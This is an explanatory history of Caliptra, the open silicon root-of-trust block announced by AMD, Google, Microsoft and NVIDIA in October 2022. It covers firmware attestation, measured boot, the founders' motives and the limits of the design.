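# The launch of Caliptra at the Open Compute Project summit in October 2022

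## How data-center chips proved their integrity before October 2022

On 18 October 2022, at the Open Compute Project Global Summit in San Jose, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, an open design for a small security block that chip makers can build into processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators. The block lets each chip prove to someone outside the machine which firmware it started with.

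Firmware is the low-level software that a chip runs before any operating system starts, and a server contains a lot of it. In *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Regenscheid (2017) wrote that one system can have tens or even hundreds of microcontrollers with programmable firmware. These microcontrollers are in network cards, storage controllers and graphics processors as well as on the motherboard.

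### Why attackers go after firmware

Firmware is a good target for attackers because it runs before the operating system. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes how a Google server boots. The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that administrators use to run the server remotely, lets the main processor out of reset. The processor loads its first firmware from a flash memory chip. That firmware sets up the hardware and loads a boot loader, which loads the operating system. Code that runs early can alter everything that runs later, and a virus scanner inside the operating system runs on top of the code it would need to inspect.

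Reinstalling the operating system does not remove malicious firmware, because firmware is stored in its own flash memory and not on the disk. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2021), another NIST draft, gives the example of LoJax, malware discovered in August 2018 that infected the boot firmware, survived reinstallation of the operating system and evaded standard virus scans. According to the draft, such attacks were still rare but becoming more common, and recovering from one in a cloud data center could mean spending weeks rebuilding or replacing servers one by one.

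### What a cloud customer would want to check

A whole physical server rented from a cloud provider may already have passed through dozens of "owners", each with direct control over the hardware, according to Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019). Researchers at Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, tested the danger on IBM's SoftLayer cloud. They rented a server, made a small change to its BMC firmware and returned it. They then watched for the same serial number, rented the machine again from a different account and found the change still there. The Register reported in *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* (2019) that IBM said it now forced every BMC back to factory firmware between customers and had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

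That fixed the problem at IBM, but the next customer still had to trust IBM's claim that it was fixed. Evidence that a customer could check starts with a **measurement**, a cryptographic digest of a piece of code or a setting, recorded before it takes effect. Changing even one bit of the firmware produces a different digest. Each stage of startup measures the next before handing over control, forming what engineers call a chain of trust.

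The digests have to go somewhere that later code cannot rewrite. The usual place has been a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standalone chip that stores keys and measurements. Software cannot simply write a value into one of the TPM's measurement registers. It can only "extend" the register, and the TPM then computes

new value = hash(old value followed by new digest).

Malware that starts late in the sequence can add more digests, but it cannot produce the value that a clean startup would have left.

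**Attestation** is a signed report of these measurements. Typically, the customer sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the register values, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the values with the expected ones. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report that showed the expected values.

Someone has to supply the expected values, and this step is less secure than the cryptography. NVIDIA's *Measured boot attestation*, documentation for software that manages rented servers, describes an approach called "trust on first use". The operator assumes that a new machine arrives clean, stores its first measurements as "golden values" and checks later measurements against them, including after a tenant returns the machine. Because the first measurements are trusted, a machine that arrived with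 altered firmware would pass these checks.

The boot loader's digest can't be trusted if tampered firmware computed it, and the firmware's own digest depends on whatever ran before that. This regress stops at the **root of trust**, the part of a chip or server that every later security check depends on and that nothing else checks. NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry calls it "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." Under an ISO definition, which AKIT's *root of trust* entry reproduces, the component must always behave as expected because nobody could detect it misbehaving. Designers therefore try to keep the root of trust small, and they often put its first code in read-only memory, which later updates can't change.

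**Confidential computing** is designed for customers who distrust the cloud operator as well as earlier tenants. It uses hardware to protect data while a chip is processing it, for instance by encrypting or isolating memory, so that even the operator's administrators cannot read it. Attestation makes this protection usable. Bartock and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the customer sends the data encrypted and releases the key only after the server's report passes verification.

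The report has to cover settings as well as code, because a debug mode that let the operator read a tenant's unencrypted registers would defeat the protection even if all the firmware were genuine. *Caliptra*, the version 1.0 specification from CHIPS Alliance, the Linux Foundation project that hosts the design's code, uses this case to explain why the measurement should include configuration. The report also has to cover every chip that handles the data. A clean result from the main processor is not enough if the data then goes to a graphics chip that cannot report anything.

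### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot checks the digital signature on each piece of code and runs only code with a valid one. Measured boot records what code runs without blocking any of it, and whoever reads the report decides whether that code is acceptable.

Suppose a vendor signed a firmware version last year and researchers have since found a vulnerability in it. Secure boot will still run that version unless the vendor has revoked it, because the signature is valid. Measured boot will run it too, but the digest identifies the exact version, so a customer who knows about the vulnerability can decline to send any data. Secure boot works better against unsigned malware because it stops the malware from running, while measured boot lets it run and exposes it only to someone who requests the report and reads it.

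Secure boot alone gives an outsider no evidence to examine, so a server that skipped the signature check can look the same over the network as one that passed it. The Open Compute Project's specifications require secure boot and attestation as separate capabilities.

### A separate chip or a block inside the processor

A root of trust can be discrete (a separate chip on the motherboard) or integrated (a block inside the chip whose firmware it measures). An integrated root of trust is usually part of a system on a chip (SoC), which combines many functional units in one chip or package.

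The discrete version is easier for a cloud operator to adopt, because the operator can use the same security chip on boards with different companies' processors without waiting for those companies to redesign their silicon. But a discrete TPM exchanges data with the processor over a bus on the circuit board, and someone with physical access can attach a probe to it. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Pluton Processors* (2020) cited a demonstration by Pulse Security of how to read the keys for BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, off the TPM's bus.

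An attacker can also falsify the measurements, because the TPM receives only digests of the firmware over the bus, not the firmware itself. Someone who inserts a small device called an interposer into the bus can run altered firmware on the processor and replace its digests with those a clean machine would send. The TPM then signs a false report with its genuine key. At the 2022 summit, Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, listed both stolen secrets and falsified measurements as dangers.

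A similar attack works on the bus to the flash memory. An interposer there can send clean firmware to a security chip and different code to the processor. CHIPS Alliance says a physical attacker with "reasonable skill" could do this.

Inside an SoC, the corresponding connections run through the silicon, so an attacker has to open the package or disturb the chip from outside with voltage glitches or electromagnetic pulses. Both take more equipment and expertise. Such attacks remain possible, and the Caliptra specification explicitly excludes those that open the package from its threat model. The board-level chip also still has a role. The specification relies on an external root of trust for firmware updates and recovery, on the grounds that an attacker with physical access can block those functions wherever they are located.

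The integrated approach had a precedent in PCs. Microsoft (2020) had announced Pluton, a security processor built into the CPU, together with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, and traced the design back to the Xbox One console of 2013. But Microsoft wrote and maintained Pluton's firmware and planned to deliver it through Windows Update, which suits a Windows laptop better than a server in a Google data center. Another remedy is to keep the security chip separate and encrypt its traffic with the CPU. Microsoft, Google, Infineon and Intel presented Project Kirkland, which does this for TPMs, at the same summit as Caliptra.

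### Cerberus, Titan and OpenTitan

Three earlier projects had tried to give servers a root of trust for their firmware, and all three used a separate chip.

Microsoft took the first of them, Project Cerberus, to the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that Facebook started in 2011 to share data-center hardware designs. Its members include the operators of very large data centers and their suppliers. Members contribute specifications or full designs, which OCP publishes for other companies to download, change and build from. For example, Microsoft contributed its Project Olympus server design when it was about half finished, so that others could shape it. Microsoft reported that by November 2017 the contribution was complete and covered 19 specifications, and manufacturers such as Wiwynn and ZT Systems were selling the hardware.

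Microsoft's Cerberus is a microcontroller that sits between the host and the flash memory that stores the firmware. It intercepts each access over the Serial Peripheral Interface (SPI) bus, so it can measure the firmware and block unauthorized changes at startup and while the server is running. Microsoft designed it to protect against malware, insiders with access to the hardware, and tampering in the supply chain.

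The first Cerberus draft, however, covered only motherboard firmware, with graphics processors, network cards and drives to follow "over time". In March 2018, Microsoft was still "on the verge" of contributing the hardware implementation (Microsoft, 2018). A chip that monitors the flash bus can verify what crosses that bus, but not what happens inside the processor. Microsoft nearly conceded this in 2020, when it presented Pluton as a complement that would give the CPU a secure identity for Cerberus to attest.

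Google's Titan, also from 2017, had a similar position on the board and a stricter startup routine. At power-on, Titan runs code from its own read-only memory, tests its memory for tampering and verifies its own firmware. It then verifies the host's boot firmware in flash, and only then signals that the rest of the machine may leave reset. Savagaonkar and Porter called the result "first-instruction integrity", meaning that Google knows what ran on the machine from the first instruction.

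Titan also had an identity system. Google recorded unique key material for each chip at manufacture, and a certification authority, controlled by a quorum of administrators, issued certificates against that record. Because the digest of Titan's firmware feeds into its keys, Google could fix a bug and then issue certificates that only patched chips could use. The system was of little direct use to anyone else because the certificates and the records behind them were Google's. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Designing Open Source Data Center Security Chip* described Titan as proprietary.

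OpenTitan was a response to the secrecy around these chips. In *lowRISC's OpenTitan Aims to Provide a RISC-V Root of Trust*, Halfacree quoted Dominic Rizzo, the project's lead at Google, as complaining that customers had to trust proprietary chips they could not fully inspect. Google's *OpenTitan* (2019) announced the project on 5 November of that year. The nonprofit company lowRISC managed it, and the partners included ETH Zurich, Nuvoton and Western Digital. They planned to publish reference firmware and the whole logical design, from the processor core to the random number generator, for use in servers, network cards, phones and other devices.

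This answered the objection about inspection, but the first OpenTitan design, Earl Grey, was another discrete chip with the same exposed wire. The project's own timeline, OpenTitan, dates the first validated silicon to February 2024, so nobody could buy the chip in October 2022.

### One chip, several cloud customers

In 2021, a hypothetical company designing an AI accelerator might have hoped to sell it to Microsoft, Google and a third cloud provider. Microsoft's servers used Cerberus, which was supposed to extend to accelerators eventually. Google's used Titan, with Google's own certificates. The third provider may have had something else, or nothing. None of these supplied the part that had to go inside the accelerator, so the company would have had to design or license its own root of trust and then convince three security teams that it worked, while a competitor did the same job differently.

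The people who had to operate the resulting servers complained about the variety of designs. In slides for Hot Chips (2023), an annual chip-design conference, Caliptra's founders drew a server whose components carried root of trust A, root of trust B or none at all, and a customer trying to make sense of the reports. They called the variety a "massive drain" on operations. The size of the drain is hard to judge, because they gave no figures and had a replacement to promote. The mismatch itself is easier to believe, since the published designs were plainly incompatible. Mark Papermaster, chief technology officer of the chip maker AMD, also complained, telling reporters at the launch that the industry had been heading for "a number of bifurcated solutions", according to Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust*.

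## The announcement of 18 October 2022 and the founders' reasons

The Open Compute Project published the main announcement, with a statement from each of the four companies. Microsoft and Google also wrote about Caliptra in blog posts. Google listed it as one of four announcements, between a plan for more modular servers and an effort to track processors that silently miscalculate. Microsoft presented it alongside a new BMC, a server chassis and Project Kirkland.

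### What the public could download

The public could download version 0.5 of the specification that day. Russinovich and his co-author Bryan Kelly, a hardware architect at Microsoft, described it as a series of documents on architecture, integration and implementation. OCP asked for comments on the draft and scheduled a session about it for two days later. According to Petri's *Microsoft Partners with AMD, Google, & NVIDIA to Announce "Caliptra"*, Microsoft planned to launch the final standard in early 2023.

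It is less clear what happened to the code. Caliptra is an IP block, a reusable piece of chip design that different companies can place inside their own chips. To do that, they need its register-transfer level (RTL) code, from which design tools generate a digital circuit. With only a specification, each company would have to design its own circuit, which would bring back some of the variety the industry was trying to eliminate.

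In a statement for AMD, Papermaster welcomed the "availability of Caliptra 0.5 RTL through the CHIPS Alliance". In the same announcement, OCP wrote that the team was "making available initial code". Russinovich and Kelly, however, said the RTL "will be made available", along with firmware in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Google's Partha Ranganathan was the most cautious. In *Announcing open innovations for a new era of systems design* (2022), he promised initial code "in the coming months".

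Google's wording was the most accurate. The founders' 2023 slides for Hot Chips say that Caliptra was open-sourced on 18 October 2022, but the same slide says that the RTL and the read-only memory code were released in August 2023, with the rest of the firmware to follow. The founders also announced that taking part would no longer require a non-disclosure agreement, which implies that it had until then. AMD's statement may therefore have been true for companies that had signed one. That reading still has a problem, because Caliptra did not formally join the CHIPS Alliance until eight weeks after the launch. For everyone else, the "open source root of trust" announced in October 2022 consisted of a draft specification and a promise to release code later.

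### Two buyers and two sellers

Google and Microsoft buy chips in very large numbers, so they want the same security block from every supplier. AMD and NVIDIA sell chips, and would rather build one block for all their customers than a different one for each. Google and Microsoft also design some chips for their own data centers.

Ranganathan, a vice president at Google Cloud who also sat on OCP's board, wrote that confidential computing and other uses would need attestation from each chip or package. Ranganathan also expected outside contributors to strengthen an open design faster than one company could. According to the Google post, improvements in ordinary processors had plateaued, so Google foresaw "multi-brained" servers with the work spread over host processors, accelerators and separate trays of memory. Ranganathan wrote that such a server would need a standardized root of trust, among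 other things.

Lagar-Cavilla (2022), a Google engineer, put the buyer's view more bluntly to the storage industry in *Setting the Security Standard for OCP Hardware*, listing among the OCP security project's goals that security should be "a base requirement, not a differentiator". Lagar-Cavilla asked drive makers to make it "boring and consistent", and called for somebody to write open RTL for a root of trust. Two years later, Shah (2024) reported in *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* that, according to Lagar-Cavilla, Google was putting Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers to ensure that their processors, drives and BMCs included it too.

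Russinovich and Kelly began with confidential computing, which Microsoft sells as an Azure service. They wrote that demand for it was growing "from cloud to edge", including on servers outside the big data centers, and that this growth exposed more hardware to attack and called for stronger physical security. They wanted the mechanisms that protect customers' data to be consistent, and open enough for outsiders to examine.

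Kelly was more specific about consistency in remarks quoted in *Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips*, published by the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis. Kelly said the firmware had to be open source and that neither a manufacturer nor a cloud company could run a proprietary version. Kelly also wanted to keep extra features out, having seen "great security technologies getting compromised by other great ideas from management". Each feature added to the protected area brings more code that could contain a flaw.

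AMD had perhaps the most direct reason to worry about diverging designs. It sells server processors to both cloud companies, and each additional root of trust would be another circuit to integrate, test and maintain. Security Boulevard quoted Papermaster as calling the developing split "just not good for anyone". Hemaprabhu Jayanna, a director of product security at AMD, made the same argument as Kelly from a seller's perspective. SemiAnalysis quoted Jayanna as saying that Caliptra was about consistency and not differentiation, and that vendors' "value adds" did not belong in it.

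Paul Chou, NVIDIA's director of platform architecture and security, gave the vaguest of the four statements. He said NVIDIA was working on "secure, scalable and standardized security protocols across confidential devices", which required collaboration. It's hard to find a motive particular to NVIDIA in this. Menting (2025), an analyst at ABI Research, later suggested one in *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*. Menting noted that NVIDIA had its own proprietary root of trust for each family of chips, and argued that both NVIDIA and AMD wanted to keep the open and proprietary options available. Membership would then have been a small commitment that gave NVIDIA a say in the design in case the cloud companies insisted on Caliptra.

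Menting also wrote that the buyers, cloud companies, wanted control of "the bottom of the stack", the hardware functions that all their other security depends on. They could have designed proprietary blocks and pressed suppliers to use them, but this would have been expensive and caused friction. An open design gives them much of the same control with less conflict. Menting was writing three years after the launch, and none of the founders described their aims this way in October 2022, but the interpretation fits what Google told Shah about its suppliers.

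### How the four companies came together

OCP wrote only that the four companies "came together". SemiAnalysis, which had talked to a few engineers at the summit, gave a fuller account, hedged with "seems" and "our understanding". In that account, Google and Microsoft each wanted a different root of trust in their own chips and in their suppliers' chips. AMD received both requests and tried to get the two customers to agree. The three then set out to create an open standard resembling Google's Titan but backed by more companies, and NVIDIA joined later.

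This account is one outlet's reconstruction from unnamed engineers, and the official texts neither confirm nor contradict the part about AMD. Papermaster's complaint about bifurcated solutions fits the claim that AMD had received two incompatible requests. AMD may well have forced Google and Microsoft to address the problem, but the two companies already had a regular place to discuss it at OCP. Lagar-Cavilla's slides listed Nate Klein of Google and Bryan Kelly of Microsoft as joint leaders of OCP's security project, and both companies had seats on the OCP board.

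SemiAnalysis wrote that NVIDIA had joined "more recently" and "will begin contributing", which is a little hard to reconcile with the official account, in which Russinovich and Kelly credited experts at all four companies with the design. Both could be true if NVIDIA's engineers reviewed the specification before they wrote any code. The project has consistently listed NVIDIA as a founder. In version 2.0 of the specification, from July 2025, CHIPS Alliance named Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips as committed to Caliptra, but no NVIDIA product.

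Google and Microsoft compete in the cloud, and AMD and NVIDIA compete on chips. An interview published by Western Digital (2024) attributed their cooperation to "the magic of open source". Commercial interest explains some of it. If customers regard firmware attestation as a basic requirement, a company gains little by having its own version and saves money by sharing one. Agreeing on what to share was harder, and the 2025 specification describes it as "challenging to align partners" on a common core.

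### Confidential computing, supply chains and AI

Writers on Caliptra usually give it two purposes, confidential computing and supply-chain security. Confidential computing appears throughout the launch texts. OCP wrote that it requires "each individual chip" to prove that it is trustworthy, Google and Microsoft both gave it as a reason, and Chou referred to "confidential devices". Only Papermaster did not mention it, either in the AMD statement or in the remarks to reporters. The one reason that all four companies gave in some form was the need for a common design.

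Supply-chain security is missing from all three launch posts. OCP's chief executive, George Tchaparian, used the words "supply chains" in a statement reproduced by Converge Digest, but he was talking about getting hardware to customers in emerging markets. SemiAnalysis warned about attacks and told its readers that a root of trust can guard against unauthorized chips and tampered firmware.

CHIPS Alliance, like the commentators, connected Caliptra with supply chain security. In version 1.0 of the specification, released in March 2024, it wrote that the design addresses "the basics of supply chain security use cases", and listed two. The first is proof that a chip is running genuine firmware, with the manufacturer vouching for it and the owner authorizing updates. The second is secure control over the chip's configuration and changes in its lifecycle state. Security Boulevard quoted several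 passages from version 0.5, and none mentions the supply chain, so the best evidence for this motive dates from about a year and a half after the launch.

The founders also meant something narrower than the phrase suggests. If somebody replaces the firmware on a network card between the factory and a data center, Caliptra's signed measurements should expose the change. But a thief at the factory who copies the secret from which the card derives its identity could sign convincing reports on another device. The specification calls security during manufacturing critical but leaves it out of scope. Lagar-Cavilla's slides likewise placed supply-chain attacks "(mostly)" outside the scope of OCP's security work in general.

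Both purposes use the same mechanism. A hospital renting a server can check the signed report before it sends patient records, and Microsoft can check the same kind of report when a shipment of servers arrives. In October 2022, the founders chose to talk about uses like the hospital's, probably because Microsoft and other cloud companies could sell confidential computing as a service.

The founders said almost nothing about AI. In OCP's announcement, the term appears only in the standard paragraph about the foundation at the end. Russinovich and Kelly used it when describing the chassis, which could hold equipment for AI among other things. Ranganathan didn't use it. All three texts mentioned accelerators or graphics chips, but only as hardware that Caliptra could go into or that servers would contain. None discussed protecting AI models or training data. The launch came six weeks before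 the release of ChatGPT. By 2026 the emphasis had changed, and CHIPS Alliance (2026) was advertising a summit panel on how Caliptra and other open projects could provide "end-to-end attestation of AI workloads". The original purpose applied readily to AI, since an AI company that sends a model to a rented accelerator has much the same worry as the hospital.

### How OCP and the CHIPS Alliance divided the work

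Russinovich and Kelly had already written at the launch that the RTL and firmware would be developed under the CHIPS Alliance. OCP and the Linux Foundation, which hosts the CHIPS Alliance, announced a broader collaboration at the same time. Tchaparian described OCP's part as hardware specifications and the Linux Foundation's as open-source software development. In the same article, Ashish Nadkarni of the research firm IDC argued for joining the two because, when separate groups develop hardware and software, vendors have to do the integration themselves and many ideas never reach a product.

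CHIPS Alliance (2022) announced on 13 December 2022 that Caliptra had formally joined. The alliance took charge of the RTL, the firmware and the verification suite, the tests used to check that a circuit behaves as designed. OCP kept the hardware specification. Caliptra's governance came under the alliance's technical steering committee. Google and AMD were already members because of other projects, while Microsoft joined at the Platinum level and NVIDIA at Silver.

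The alliance already hosted one important part of Caliptra's design, a small processor core called VeeR. The core is based on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can use without paying for a license. VeeR's RTL was available under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets companies use and change the code, including in commercial products. In December 2022, engineers could therefore study the processor core, but the block around it was still months from public release.

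In practice, both organizations handle documentation. CHIPS Alliance keeps the evolving documentation in the same repository as the source code, and OCP publishes the major revisions of the specification. A chip designer can therefore follow changes to the code and documentation together, and a buyer writing a contract can cite a numbered version from OCP.

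## How the announced design works

The October 2022 draft described a block that would only give the chip an identity, record what it boots and sign the record. At the launch, Russinovich and Kelly listed six properties the block should have: identity, compartmentalization, measurement, renewable security, ownership and attestation. Each corresponds to a step between power-on and the signed record. CHIPS Alliance supplied most of the design's detail later, in version 1.0 of the specification and a companion hardware document.

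### The parts of the block

Caliptra is a small computer inside a much larger chip, with a 32-bit VeeR core as its processor. In version 1.1 of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, the core has 128 KiB of memory for instructions, another 128 KiB for data, and 48 KiB of read-only memory (ROM) containing the first code it runs. Separate cryptographic circuits compute digests, create and check digital signatures, generate random numbers and decrypt the chip's stored secret.

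The keys are stored in a vault with 32 slots, which the processor cannot read. Firmware can only select a slot and instruct a cryptographic engine to use its key, which the engine fetches over its own wiring. A firmware bug might therefore let an attacker misuse a key, but not copy it out. A second vault contains 32 measurement registers of 384 bits each.

The rest of the SoC communicates with Caliptra through a mailbox, a 128 KiB shared buffer. A requester locks the mailbox, writes a command and its data, and waits for the result. Caliptra cannot start a transaction on the chip's bus, according to the founders' Hot Chips slides, and nothing outside the block can write directly to its instruction or data memory. Russinovich and Kelly called this kind of isolation *compartmentalization*.

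### From power-on to an identity

The SoC's fuses are memory cells that the manufacturer or owner can program only once. At power-on, the SoC copies a set of values from them into Caliptra's registers, then locks the registers. One of the values is an encrypted secret unique to that chip. Caliptra's hardware decrypts the secret into the key vault, uses it to derive a key pair and then erases it. If the chip is in debug mode, Caliptra uses dummy values instead, so that an engineer with debugging access cannot sign reports as the production chip.

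This key pair gives the chip its *identity*. The chip maker certifies the public key during manufacturing, and the certificate expires at the end of the year 9999. The key never changes, so version 1.0 of the specification adds a second identity key in case the secret is stolen at the factory. The second key also depends on random values that the owner can program into the fuses after delivery, so a thief who has only the factory secret cannot derive it. The owner still has to register the second key carefully, because during registration the thief could use the stolen factory key to vouch for a forged one.

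### Loading Caliptra's firmware

Caliptra's ROM now signals that it is ready, and the SoC puts Caliptra's firmware in the mailbox. The firmware consists of a small first-stage program and a larger runtime program. The ROM checks that the vendor's public keys match a digest in the fuses, that the key in use is not revoked and that the vendor's signature is valid. If the owner has put a digest of its own keys in the fuses, the ROM requires the owner's signature too.

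These checks provide less *ownership* than the launch post suggested. Russinovich and Kelly described verification of "all mutable firmware loaded into an SoC", but in version 1.0, Caliptra enforces signatures only on its own firmware. It can check a signature on other firmware if the SoC requests it, but the SoC controls how the result is used.

*Measurement* comes next. The ROM adds the first-stage program's digest to a register, using the same rule as a TPM:

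R_new = H(R_old || digest)

H is the hash function SHA-384, and the two bars mean that one value follows the other. The old value is part of the input, so the result depends on every digest so far and on their order. Firmware can clear some registers unless it has locked them, and a lock lasts until the chip loses power.

The ROM also uses the digest to make a key. Caliptra follows the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard that derives a device's keys from a chip secret and the digests of its firmware:

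next secret = KDF(current secret, H(next code))

KDF stands for key derivation function, a calculation that is infeasible to reverse. Caliptra uses HMAC, a hash that takes a secret key. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) also allows a plain hash of the two inputs, but notes that HMAC protects the chip secret better.

The ROM combines the secret behind the second identity key with the first-stage program's digest and the chip's settings, including whether debugging is locked, to produce the first-stage program's secret. The first-stage program then combines its secret with the runtime program's digest to produce the runtime program's secret. Each secret yields a key pair. Each stage also signs a certificate containing the next stage's public key and digest, so no program certifies its own key and digest. The first-stage program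 then makes its own secret inaccessible to the runtime program.

The registers only record which code ran, while the derived secrets also determine which keys that code can use. This is the basis of *renewable security*, which Russinovich and Kelly described as the ability to bring hardware forward to a secure state. If an attacker takes control of a buggy runtime program, they can sign messages with its key. After the vendor releases a fix, the patched program has a new digest and therefore a new secret, which the attacker cannot compute from the old one. The attacker can still sign with the old key, but its certificate identifies the buggy version, so a verifier can reject those signatures.

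### Measuring the rest of the chip

The SoC's firmware starts in stages, and each stage sends Caliptra the digest of the next before running it. Caliptra's ROM can accept up to eight digests before Caliptra's firmware is running. If the SoC sends more than eight, version 1.0 requires it to disable attestation until the next full restart, presumably because a report with missing entries would mislead its reader.

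The version 0.5 draft seems to have assigned this work to Caliptra, which, according to Security Boulevard, "must boot the SoC" and "measure the mutable code it loads". In version 1.0, CHIPS Alliance made the SoC responsible for measuring its own code and delivering the results, so the report is only as trustworthy as the SoC's startup code. The threat table in version 1.0 includes an SoC that sends manipulated measurements but lists no mitigation.

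*Attestation* is the last step. A verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, and Caliptra's hardware computes

report digest = H(R_0 || R_1 || … || R_31 || nonce)

and signs the result. Firmware can request this signature, but it cannot choose the key or leave out a register. The verifier also needs the certificates and a log of the individual digests. CHIPS Alliance (2025), in version 2.0 of the specification, put the time to boot and generate the chain of DICE keys at under 200 milliseconds.

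### One altered byte

Changing one byte of a program can be enough to make a failed password check succeed. If an attacker changes a byte of Caliptra's runtime program in flash memory, the program's digest no longer matches the expected digest listed in a table in the firmware image. The ROM detects the mismatch and does not run the program.

The attacker could write d′ into the table, but the signed header contains a digest of the table. Changing the header as well would make the vendor's signature invalid. Signing again with a different key would fail too, because the fuses contain a digest of the vendor's keys. The altered program never runs, so Caliptra signals a fatal error to the SoC and the verifier gets no report.

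The outcome can be different if the attacker changes a byte in the SoC's boot loader, since Caliptra does not enforce that signature. The SoC's own secure boot should stop the altered code. But suppose the chip maker left the check off, or the attacker got past it with a voltage glitch. If the SoC loads three programs with digests d1, d2 and d3, and the boot loader is the second, the register should go through these values:

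R1 = H(0 || d1), R2 = H(R1 || d2), R3 = H(R2 || d3)

With the altered boot loader, it goes through these instead:

R1 = H(0 || d1), R2′ = H(R1 || d2′), R3′ = H(R2′ || d3)

The third program is unchanged, but the final value is still wrong. To hide the change, the malware would have to find a digest that turns R2′ back into R3, which is computationally infeasible. The chip boots and signs a genuine report containing R3′, so detecting the change depends on the verifier.

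Caliptra can also reject an outdated program that has a valid signature. Each signed Caliptra image has a security version number, and the fuses store a minimum that can only increase. The ROM refuses any image below that minimum. The fuses allow a limited number of increases (version 1.0 requires support for at least 64), and CHIPS Alliance expected vendors to use them sparingly. A vendor may also turn the feature off and manage old versions elsewhere.

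Suppose releases 1.4 and 1.5 both have security version 3, and 1.5 fixes a bug in 1.4. If an attacker reinstalls 1.4, the ROM will accept it because its signature is valid and its security version is not below the minimum. Only the digest in the report shows which release is running.

### What the verifier has to know

R3′ is just a 384-bit number. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general framework from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, describes what a verifier needs to interpret such a number. Besides the expected digests, the verifier needs a trusted public key, such as that of the chip maker's certification authority, to establish that the report came from a genuine chip, and a policy for deciding which firmware releases to accept. Someone has to keep all of this current, because a verifier whose policy still lists 1.4 as acceptable will approve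 the machine with the old bug.

The verifier may also want to know what ran earlier. Caliptra can replace its own firmware without restarting the machine, and a snapshot of the current version would hide any version that ran in between. Version 1.0 therefore keeps two kinds of register, one for the current firmware and one for everything since the last full restart. Take a device that went from version A to C, and another that went from A through a faulty version B to C. Both now run C and have the same current measurement. Their cumulative registers differ:

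H(H(0 || A) || C) and H(H(H(0 || A) || B) || C)

A, B and C are the digests of the three versions. The verifier replays the log and checks that the result matches the cumulative value. The log needs no protection of its own, because removing B from it would make the result differ. While the version with digest B was running, it could have altered other measurements in Caliptra's ordinary memory, but it could not have removed its own digest from the register.

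### Why update and recovery were left out

NIST's guidelines for resilient firmware call for protection, detection and recovery. Caliptra detects corruption in its own firmware and supplies measurements that the SoC can use to detect corruption elsewhere. When the ROM rejects an image, Caliptra notifies the SoC, and another component has to find a good copy.

The practical argument for this omission may have mattered more than CHIPS Alliance's point about physical attackers. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that a chip company could adopt Caliptra without redesigning its update process or its system of backup firmware images. Four companies can also agree more easily on a short list of functions than on a long one. The founders' slides compared Caliptra to a door that records who enters a room, however the room is decorated.

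Recovery could still work differently on every chip, so the operators who complained about incompatible designs would get only part of what they wanted. CHIPS Alliance later added an optional subsystem for update and recovery in version 2.0.

SemiAnalysis described two ways to integrate Caliptra. On older designs, the SoC's existing boot ROM would remain trusted and would control the order in which firmware loads. On newer ones, Caliptra would control that sequence, the resets and the connections used for booting. Caliptra would handle identity, measurement and attestation in both. The older arrangement is easier to add to an existing chip, but the verifier must trust the chip maker's proprietary boot ROM as well as Caliptra's published code. The newer one requires more redesign but removes much of the dependence on that ROM.

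Size was unlikely to be an obstacle. An engineer on the project told SemiAnalysis that the block would take up "well under" 1 mm² on a 7 nm-class process. On a hypothetical 500 mm² server processor, even a full square millimeter would be 0.2% of the area. The engineer made the estimate before any chip containing Caliptra existed, but it seems to have held up. The figure for version 2.0 is about a quarter of a square millimeter on modern processes. CHIPS Alliance also saw a security benefit in the small size, because an attacker measuring power consumption would have to pick out Caliptra's signal from the noise of a much larger chip.

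The specification also leaves several jobs to the chip maker. Version 0.5 already excluded fitting the design to a particular factory's process, physical countermeasures, analog circuits, and testing and initialization after manufacturing. Version 1.0 lists certification separately, so a company that needs a government security certificate for its product has to obtain it itself.

Although the design generally excludes physical countermeasures, the published signing circuit randomizes its intermediate values to make power measurements less useful. The hardware specification reports that a test of 20,000 signing operations detected no leakage of the private key. Each manufacturer decides whether and how to shield the fuses that contain the chip's secret, so two chips with identical Caliptra code could differ considerably in their resistance to laboratory attacks.

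### What a valid report does not prove

A valid report identifies the approved firmware, but approved firmware can have bugs. If researchers later find a serious flaw in release 1.5, its digest will not change, and every valid report identifying that release will have come from a vulnerable machine.

The report also describes code only as it was when it loaded. An attacker who exploits a flaw an hour later can take control of the running program without changing its recorded digest. The nonce proves that the chip signed the report recently, but the IETF document points out that the report's measurements may be much older than the signature.

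The report also cannot be used to verify the parts that produce it. According to the Trusted Computing Group, changes to the component that performs the DICE calculation do not show up in the derived secret, so users have to trust that component. In Caliptra, this means the ROM and the hardware around it. The signature also cannot establish whether a manufactured chip matches the published code.

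Manufacturing is another weak point. CHIPS Alliance acknowledged in version 1.0 that an attacker between the chip and the certification authority could submit their own key and have it certified as a genuine Caliptra identity. The attacker could then use that key to sign reports containing the digests of good firmware, and those reports would pass the certificate check.

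## Reactions to the launch and how the early predictions turned out

### Intel's absence

Journalists and readers quickly noticed that Intel, then the largest maker of server processors, was not among the founders. McCurdy called this "potentially notable" in *The next generation of compute hardware should be a lot more secure*. A commenter on Phoronix's *AMD, Google, Microsoft & NVIDIA Announce "Caliptra" Open-Source Root of Trust* noted that Arm was also missing, and that the specification's revision history listed AMD, Google and Microsoft but not NVIDIA. The latter fits SemiAnalysis's account of NVIDIA as a latecomer. A SemiAnalysis reader asked whether Intel, Qualcomm and Ampere would join, and was told that they would eventually have to if they wanted to sell to Microsoft and Google.

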